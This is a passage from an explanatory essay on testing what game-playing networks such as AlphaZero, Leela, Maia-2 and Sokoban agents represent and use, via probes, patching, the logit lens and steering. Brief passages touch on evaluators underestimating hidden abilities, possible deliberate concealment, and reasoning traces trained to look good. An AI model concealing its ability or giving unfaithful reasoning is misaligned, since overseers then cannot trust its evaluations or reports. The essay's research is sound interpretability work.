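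Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had trained these probes on standard chess, so the probes may have become less accurate even if the network still represented the concepts.

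However, when McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations into patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a later search for concepts that people lack and an attempt to teach them to grandmasters.

### When an explanation disagrees with the rules

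Attribution methods try to explain a single answer by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, tested several of them against the rules of chess. They collected 30 million positions from online games, split about equally among no check, check and checkmate, and had a program mark the squares that explain each label. For checkmate, it marks the square of every piece whose removal would end the checkmate. Mücke and Pfahler call these explanations "near ground-truth" because other explanations can be equally valid.

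They then trained a network to sort positions into the three classes, and it correctly classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions. In one checkmate, four attribution methods all highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave low scores to two essential pawns. One pawn guarded a square the king could otherwise escape to, and the other blocked the king's path.

The methods may have missed the network's use of the pawns, or they may have correctly described a network that had learned a shortcut, such as treating most checks by a nearby queen as checkmate. To find out, we could remove the pawn that guards the escape square, which makes the position only a check. If the network still answers "checkmate", it was not using that pawn properly.

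Mücke and Pfahler's results include something close to this test. One of their methods, feature ablation, removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. Across the checkmates, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the rule-based explanations. The four methods in the example all use gradients, which estimate the effect of very small changes to the input, and their correlations ranged from about 0.47 to 0.72. This suggests that the network usually depended on the essential pieces and that the lower correlations came from flaws in the gradient methods. The paper ranks a gradient method closest to the rule-based explanations for checkmate, but it uses measures that also depend on the overall size of a method's scores.

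For positions with no check, every method had a correlation close to zero. This may be because the answer key marks every square the opponent controls, while a network only has to determine that nothing attacks the king.

### Motifs that separate good positions from bad

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses an engine to test explanations without looking inside a network. A language model proposes a motif, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", as a short program that returns true or false for any position. The method, BinProp, runs each motif on 100,000 positions that an engine labelled as winning and 100,000 that it labelled as losing. The player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a gap of more than one point unless they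 overlap too much with a better one.

To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp selects motifs that tend to hold after the better move but not after the weaker one. Press and Golubev test these motifs on 24 new positions. Eight come after the better move and keep its advantage, eight come after the weaker move, and eight come after the better move and a later mistake that loses the advantage. The last group helps identify superficial motifs. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two groups by accident, but it will often still be true after the later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

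With BinProp, the average score of Anthropic's Fable 5 model rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the best result in chess. In Go, with KataGo supplying the labels, its score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. Both scores are still lower than the average of about 35% expected from answering true or false at random for each position. Real motifs can score below random because they often produce the same answer for similar boards, which can reduce the accuracy on one group to zero.

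Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those the same models gave when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval, from 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%.

Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether the motifs "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A motif can be a good guide to which positions are better even if nothing in the engine corresponds to it.

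### Readable but unused

As with Nim, the network may not use the information that probes find inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this information may be left over from earlier processing. A possible example is imbalance, a Stockfish 8 concept that rewards certain combinations of pieces. Probes could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues predicted the value network's output from the concepts.

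*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this more directly in language models. The researchers broke the activations into features and ranked them by how much a probe relied on each one and by how strongly each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answer, though a smaller group influenced both the probe and the answer.

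A network can also use a concept that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, activation patching changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but patching there no longer changed the answer.

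One way to test whether a network uses a concept is to set up a position that requires it. Lovering and colleagues built Hex boards on which AlphaZero would lose unless it completed a particular connecting pattern, and by the end of training it passed these tests. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the information found by the probe led to these moves.

Lin and colleagues removed features from Leela's network and measured how the probability of each move changed. In one position White had a checkmate in one move, but the network gave it a probability of 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role.

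Interventions are also difficult, because researchers often can't change one concept on the board without changing others. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen can't move without exposing its own king to check, and removing the threat to the queen would also put the king in check. Researchers can change the activations instead, but this may produce combinations that never occur in real play, and the network's response to those may reveal little about how it normally chooses a move.

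## Testing whether a network looks ahead

A program can check a network's record of the current board square by square, but it is harder to show that the network considers future moves. Leela's policy network chooses a move from the current board in a single pass, without search, and a bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. The network may have learned to work through the coming moves, or it may have learned a very large stock of patterns, such as attacks that usually succeed when the king is in the corner.

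In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this network for look-ahead, which they distinguish from search. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. Search also involves comparing several lines of play.

### Which squares should matter

In one puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, which gives check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. This opens the h-file, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A network that looked ahead would need information about h4, but a network that played the knight move simply because it checks a cornered king would not.

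The solution comes from Lichess, which uses computer analysis to find puzzles with only one winning move at each of the solver's turns and supplies the principal variation. Researchers can therefore predict, before examining the network, that h4 should matter more than most other squares. Without that prediction, they could only look for squares with large effects, and some square would have the largest effect even if the network did not look ahead.

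Leela's design makes the prediction testable. The network is a transformer, like most language models, and each of its 15 layers keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for every square of the board. After the last layer, it scores each move using only the lists for the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also store information about future moves in the lists for those moves' squares.

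### Selecting puzzles and altered boards

They started with 900,000 puzzles whose solutions have at least three moves. (They count each player's moves separately, so the third move is the solver's second.) They then applied three filters:

1. A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights against Leela's 109 million, had to give every one of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less. This removed puzzles that simple patterns could solve.
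2. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%. If Leela got a puzzle wrong, nobody would know which line to look for inside it.
3. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move was predictable in principle.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates, each with one small change: an added pawn, a removed pawn or a piece on a different square. Jenner and colleagues kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's. They rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these often just created an even stronger move. They then chose the remaining change that least altered the weak network's move probabilities.

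The researchers wanted to find changes that matter for reasons a weak player would miss. In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king. When they had patched with randomly chosen positions instead, many parts of the network seemed important, so the results were not very informative. The selection relies on the two networks, so the reference solution covers only the original puzzle.

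### Patching one square at a time

To patch a square, the researchers run Leela on the altered board and save its activations. They then run it on the original board, but at one layer they replace the 768 numbers for one square with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual. If the winning move becomes much less likely, that square held information the network needed.

They measured the change in log odds:

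log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the winning move. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero.

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's target and the altered square. Those largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it picks the most important of the 61 squares after the fact.

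The original and altered boards usually look the same at the third move's target. Any difference in the network's activations there must come from information it has already brought in from elsewhere on the board.

The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in late ones. Both results were expected, given where the boards differ and how the network scores moves. It was puzzling that the target square of the opponent's reply did not have a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

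This test shows that the winning move loses probability, but not which move should replace it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* uses a stricter design for language models, with 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the location of one opposing piece. Each board has a single best move, which is different for the two boards in a pair, so the reference system identifies both the move that patching should make less likely and the one it should make more likely.

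### Removing links between squares

Leela, a transformer, passes information between squares through 360 attention heads. Each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Each weight determines how much information the first square takes from the second.

Patching the output of one head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head's. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. The effect was smaller in most puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

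Other heads mostly link squares that are one move apart for a particular type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they cut the links out of its target square in the rook heads, except the link back to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the move but had less access to its consequences. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Cutting links in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

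These results depend heavily on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, where removing the single link in layer 12 did less than removing the other 4,095.

### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move's target. It gives each square y a score:

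score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

Here h_y is the list of activations for square y, and h_t is the list for the first move's target square. U and V are tables of learned weights that shorten each list to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which is also how an attention head compares two squares. A standard function then turns the 64 squares' scores into probabilities.

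After layer 12, the probe found the right square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only on puzzles like the ones tested, which have one clear line that Leela solves.

### Look-ahead or a longer pattern?

Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof of learned look-ahead. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or that they know what algorithm it uses. They also did not test whether it compares lines of play. Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does, but a network could instead evaluate one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line looks bad.

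Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that the same network compares lines of play. The study used 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the other line's first move, as we would expect if both lines affected its choice. Lin and colleagues likewise found that different candidate moves in a newer Leela network depend on largely parallel pathways of features.

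Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit. The important head in layer 12 seemed to respond to the same arrangements of target squares whether they came early or late in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and no head stood out in three-move puzzles where every move went to a different square. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

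A commenter had already raised that objection under Jenner's post about the study, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Suppose a network learns that the knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a bishop on d2 that can move back to h6 and block the check. This network also needs information about h4, so patching that square would harm its play even if it never worked through the moves.

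Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between pattern recognition and look-ahead. A network might learn the rule for these exact squares, for any cornered king, or for blocked checkmates in general. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads are involved in many different positions. The commenter answered that no sharp boundary is needed, since some methods in this range are clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the same experimental results.

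I find the objection convincing as far as general search is concerned.

 The patching results show that Leela uses information about a future square, but a general method and a detailed pattern could both need it.

### Tests that could separate the two

The commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate. Researchers would remove one tactical motif from the checkmate examples but leave it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still follow the moves it knows and recognise the checkmate at the end, while one that relies on patterns would miss the forced checkmate. Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the motif was narrow, especially if both predictions shared most of the network, so a pass might not settle whether the network looks ahead.

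The same critic later ran a rougher test on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Such problems often look unlike positions from real games. If Leela's network found checkmates by calculating ahead, longer mates should be harder for it, and its value output should rise sharply when it finds one. The network chose the right first move in just over half of the problems, but it did better on longer mates. Its value output put White's winning chances at only around 40% in the mates it solved, compared with 30% in those it missed.

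Jenner suspected that these problems were so hard that Leela often chose the right first move because it looked natural, without finding the win it led to. The filter in the original study removes many such cases, because the weak network tends to find natural-looking moves too. The critic accepts that Leela may occasionally look ahead, and Jenner thinks look-ahead plausibly accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

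Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network without certain kinds of positions, such as boards with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The network still found the full solution to 54.7% of puzzles with such boards, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 4 white rooks and 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten.

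A general search would not depend on how familiar the pieces look, so the last result is evidence against the network using one. That evidence is weakened because Stockfish's top ten may omit some equally good moves on boards with so many ways to win. The puzzle result shows that the network can generalize beyond the boards it has seen. It does not show whether the network can find a new tactic, because a third queen can take part in a familiar tactic.

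### Ladders in Go

In Go, a network can judge a long sequence called a ladder without following it move by move. The attacker threatens to capture a group of stones, the defender extends the group by one stone to escape, and the attacker makes the same threat again. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them. If one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group can escape. For simple ladders, a short program can follow the path and determine exactly whether the group escapes.

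Researchers used this rule to test Leela Zero, a Go network modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. They built 50 pairs of boards, with a blocking stone on only one board in each pair. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked.

They then patched activations from the blocked boards into the clear ones. The network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Patching a single channel in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability between the two boards. Patching the next most important channel produced 15.7%.

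But this channel does not trace the ladder. Its activations looked almost the same after the researchers moved a stone so that no ladder existed. The network also seems to use separate channels for ladders in different directions, and it was much less accurate when the ladder started out unusually short or long. It appears to have learned a shortcut of detecting a stone in the right direction and combining this with other signs of a ladder.

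### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network's three layers run three times before each move.

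In the Sokoban study, an agent counts as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The labels came from what the agent later did, so this test, unlike the one in the chess study, does not require the agent to find the best solution. The probes did much better than ones trained on the board alone.

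The decoded plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when a route was blocked. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes mainly from examples like these. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, its plans became better predictions of what it would do.

For a causal test, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. They counted a test as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

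| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

As with altering the XOR in Nim, the researchers predicted a specific new action. Confirming such a prediction is stronger evidence than finding only that the old action became less probable.

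*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network contained plans that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network builds these plans. They found channels that mark the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. Some of the network's weights extend a path by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

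Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. This is much closer to a general method than anything found in Leela. The network's design helps because it applies the same weights to every square and runs its layers repeatedly, while Leela's network runs each layer once.

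### What the choice of positions leaves out

Jenner and colleagues' conclusion holds for positions with a single clear solution that Leela already finds and a weak network misses. They chose these filters by looking at puzzles rather than tuning them to the results, and the filters made the effects much clearer. But because of the filters, the study can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. According to Jenner's post, the look-ahead mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

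The filters also exclude every case where Leela looks ahead along a wrong line or finds the right line and rejects it. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), later work on Leela's networks found that the only winning move in a puzzle often appears in the middle layers before the final layer overrides it.

Jenner calls the work "only mildly useful for AI safety". People often worry that a system that has learned to search might contain an explicit goal, which its search could pursue in harmful ways. Jenner thinks Leela probably has no such separate goal, and says the results could not show whether it is trying to win or pursuing something that usually coincides with winning.

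One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that similar methods could reveal which future actions an AI system is preparing for with its current ones. Jenner agreed that this might not require finding an explicit goal, but pointed out that chess has simple rules, and that engines much stronger than Leela's network can supply the correct reason for a move. For a system acting in the real world, researchers might not have a single example where they know for certain why it acted.

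## When a network finds the right answer and gives another

A network can reach the right answer in an early layer and still output a wrong one. An ordinary test would record only the wrong answer. Looking inside the network would show that its layers favour different moves, but that is normal and usually harmless. Researchers also need to know the right answer to recognise that the network found it and then lost it.

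Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of such cases in Leela's network, the same one that Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they call these cases forgotten puzzles.

### The logit lens

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to running lists of numbers, and after the last layer an output step turns those lists into probabilities. The logit lens applies the output step to the lists from an earlier layer. This gives the answer the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

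The logit lens reads the activations through the network's own output step, unlike a probe. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) therefore treats a correct reading from the lens as more meaningful than one from a probe. It applied the lens to language models whose prompts contained examples with wrong answers, and found that the final layers made the models less accurate.

*PatchLens* (2026) notes that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model will output or which information it uses. The lens also works badly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in more than half the layers of two language models, the lens's top prediction was often the word the model had been given.

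Leela's design requires a small change to the method. Each layer has two parts, and the network rescales its lists after each part:

new h = N(a × h + f(h))

Here h is the list for one square, f is what that part of the layer computes, a is a fixed number and N is the rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling, so the lists reach the output step in roughly the form it normally receives. They added no trained weights. The tuned lens, a popular alternative, trains a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

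In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. White has to take the knight, and a rook move to h6 then gives checkmate. The lens shows how the network's preferences changed along the way:

| Black's move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (wins) | 26.7% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 49.2% | 87.5% |
| Queen to g1 | 22.7% | 49.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
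| Rook to h6 | 2.6% | 9.4% | 51.7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

The queen move gives check but loses the queen, and the rook move is the mating move played too early. Leela solved this puzzle, but along the way the winning move ranked first, dropped back and then recovered.

To test how good the provisional answers were, the researchers had the policies read from different layers play against each other. The policy from layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, layer 10 had 1082, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.) The final layer therefore adds about 600 points, even though it replaces some correct solutions with wrong ones.

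### Forgotten puzzles

The researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as the original look-ahead study had. They then kept puzzles where the correct first move ranked top in some earlier layer but not in the output. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could follow the winning line after the first move. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles. Leela solved another 23,601 puzzles that otherwise met the same criteria.

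In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela played a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. The filters favour sacrifices, so a general set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. The researchers got these estimates by playing each move on the board and running the network again. On the puzzle position itself, the network gives the solver an average winning chance of only 21.6% and a losing chance of 36.3%. After the correct move, the winning chance rises to 75.6%. The 97.0% figure therefore shows that the network can recognise a good position one move later, but it doesn't show that the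 network had recognised the win when Leela chose its move.

A correct move can also reach the top of an early layer's list by accident, because early layers tend to favour captures and 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching the target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

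The most direct test used 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. The researchers cut two links that carry information from the third move's target square to the first move's. The correct move then no longer ranked first in 32.2% of the puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut two other strong links. They treat the result as a lower bound because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead clearly contributes to some of the lost solutions, but in many of the others a simpler pattern could have ranked the right move first.

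Training did not reward these mistakes. Leela's policy network learns to match how often a search tries each move. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its tries went to the correct move. They think the positions probably never came up in training, so the network may be applying a rule that works well in other positions.

### Does a preference for safety cause the loss?

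Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this habit is safe play. To measure it, they used concept scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation:

preference = Σ P(m) × Δc(m)

P(m) is the probability a layer gives move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the concept's score. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 centipawns. Across 10,000 positions from engine games, late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

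The researchers then calculated which change to the activations would most increase each preference, and pushed the activations the opposite way, a technique called steering. The best setting acted at layer 13 and made Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the setting.

The reason steering works is less clear. On the general set, it recovered 62.4% of forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles were ones that no layer had solved. Steering may simply make Leela more aggressive, which helps because the solution to a puzzle is so often a sacrifice or a check. Forgotten puzzles do respond more often, but that may just be because Leela was closer to solving them. Its output already gives their correct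 moves a median probability of 15.9%.

Several checks support the safety explanation:

- Random changes of the same size helped much less.
- The researchers repeatedly chose the best concept, layer and strength on half of the puzzles and tested them on the other half. In all 200 random splits, the best concept was related to safety.
- Some concepts might work only because they distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from quiet moves. Concepts that did this better also tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts.
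- Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as at layer 13, and about three quarters of its benefit appeared in the final layer, where Leela loses most of the solutions.

A preference for safety is therefore a likely cause, but the tests all use positions where bold play tends to win. A stricter test would add similar positions where the sacrifice fails. Leela should still reject these sacrifices if steering only removes a harmful bias, but should start playing them if steering makes it generally reckless. Steering did make the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved. The researchers acknowledge that they have not explained how the network implements the preference and that they ran the causal tests on only one network.

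### A network that imitates weaker players

Leela's training rewards good moves, so a forgotten puzzle is a failure. Maia-2 instead predicts the move that a human with a given rating would play, including mistakes. Researchers can change the rating without changing the board or the network's weights. They can then ask whether a lower rating leaves the network with less information about the position or changes how it uses that information.

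In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran Maia-2 at 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, on Lichess positions that Stockfish had already evaluated. They found 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 switches from a worse move to Stockfish's best move as the rating rises, and never switches back. Of these, they kept the 1.15 million where the move at the lowest setting reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Because they selected only positions where Maia-2 goes wrong at the lowest setting and finds the best move at the highest, the study can help explain the gap but can't show how common such gaps are.

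The researchers defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can determine exactly from the board. Examples include a knight fork, a pinned rook and a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Probes could read these concepts with a mean accuracy of about 96% at every rating setting. Probes trained at the highest setting still reached about 93% when tested at the lowest.

Part of this result may come from Maia-2's design. One part of the network processes the board first, and the rating influences only the two layers that follow. Information about the board could pass through those layers unchanged, whether or not the network uses it to choose a move.

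Jiao and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations at low settings could support better moves. They retrained only the network's output layer, which turns 1,024 activations into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the network's weights. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move deals with the concept but the move at the lowest setting ignores it. In a second experiment, they left the output layer unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to find and amplify features related to each concept.

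| | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, rating below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, rating 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |

The last row covers only the rating settings at which the original network misses the best move. The 14.4% is low partly because of how the researchers chose the positions. That rating band contains two settings, and the original network is always wrong at the lower one.

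### Did retraining reveal skill or add it?

Jiao and colleagues argue that training the output layer on correct answers mostly reveals information already in the network rather than teaching the layer something new, because the layer can only reweight the activations it receives. As further evidence, they report that each retrained layer did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, except in the lowest rating band, so retraining had not improved play in general. They also found that accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0% when they trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating setting.

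Neither check rules out a simple shortcut. Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern an under-defended piece on one particular square, so at least 27 of the 71 must be of this kind. If the concept is an under-defended enemy piece on e4, the best move in the training and test positions deals with that piece, usually by capturing it. An output layer could do well just by giving a large bonus to captures on e4. This shortcut would work at every rating setting and fail on positions about other squares, which is what the checks found. Retraining the output layer of a network with random weights in the same way would show how much of the gain the shortcut can explain.

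Amplifying the concept features is better evidence because it does not retrain the output layer. It raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random features had almost no effect. But the researchers used correct answers to tune how many features to amplify and by how much, and attending to the chosen concept helps in every test position.

An intervention with fewer adjustable numbers has less room to add skill. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises, with the correct answers known exactly. The model answered "YES" every time, although only half of the conclusions followed.

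A probe could still distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But most of this information was already in the model's output. Its score for "YES" was always higher than its score for "NO", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, and this margin had an AUC of 0.89. When Villuri and colleagues changed a single number, the threshold for answering "YES", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

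A model can't learn to reason from one number, so this model must already have been able to separate many of the cases. But not all of that ability came from logical reasoning. A probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, probably because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible.

### Judging ability with and without an answer key

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Changing the test conditions can sometimes reveal the ability without access to the model's internals. Maia-2 finds the best move when its rating setting is higher. Leela finds the first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 nodes and in 99.1% at 2,048 nodes. An evaluator who tests a model in only one way could badly underestimate its abilities. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work like Maia-2 or that weak answers are deliberate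 concealment. Their concepts describe only the current board, so they leave out planning.

When nobody knows the right answer, a disagreement between layers is much harder to interpret. In about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles, layer 13 had the right move and the final layer replaced it, but in about 5,500 of the solved puzzles, layer 13 had a wrong move and the final layer corrected it. In practice both moves could be wrong, but even someone who knew that one of the two was right, and not which, should trust the final output and would still be wrong about 41% of the time.

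One can train a readout on questions with known answers and then use it on others. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a readout trained on a few dozen known statistics often gave better estimates than a language model's written answers. It could also improve on the written answers for a statistic with no known values to train on. The Maia-2 results are a reason for caution, because output layers trained on one concept usually made play worse on others.

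Researchers can also try to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is wrong. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding the activations to information from the output raised AUC by 0.002 to 0.06. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simpler information such as the type of question. The paper points out that an answer's correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so the model need not contain any internal sign that its answer is wrong.

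## Checking written reasoning against search algorithms and engines

A reasoning trace is easier to inspect than a network's activations, because anyone can read it and a reference system can check many of its statements one by one. But the trace is part of the model's output, so training may have shaped it to look like good reasoning.

Valid steps, a correct answer and a faithful explanation can each occur without the other two. Take the Nim position with piles of 3, 4 and 5 again, where the winning move takes two counters from the pile of 3. Three imaginary models could all go wrong there in different ways:

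- Only the steps are valid. The trace correctly calculates an XOR of 2, but the model then takes a counter from the pile of 5 for some unrelated reason.
- Only the answer is correct. The trace gives the XOR as 7, but the model makes the winning move because it always takes two from the smallest pile.
- Only the explanation is faithful. The trace gives the XOR as 3, and the model therefore takes the whole pile of 3, which loses. If someone changed the written 3 to a 2, the model would make the winning move.

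### How a validator replays a search

Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check because a sentence can have several reasonable readings. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to write out the steps of a known algorithm. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this with A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n a score:

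f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

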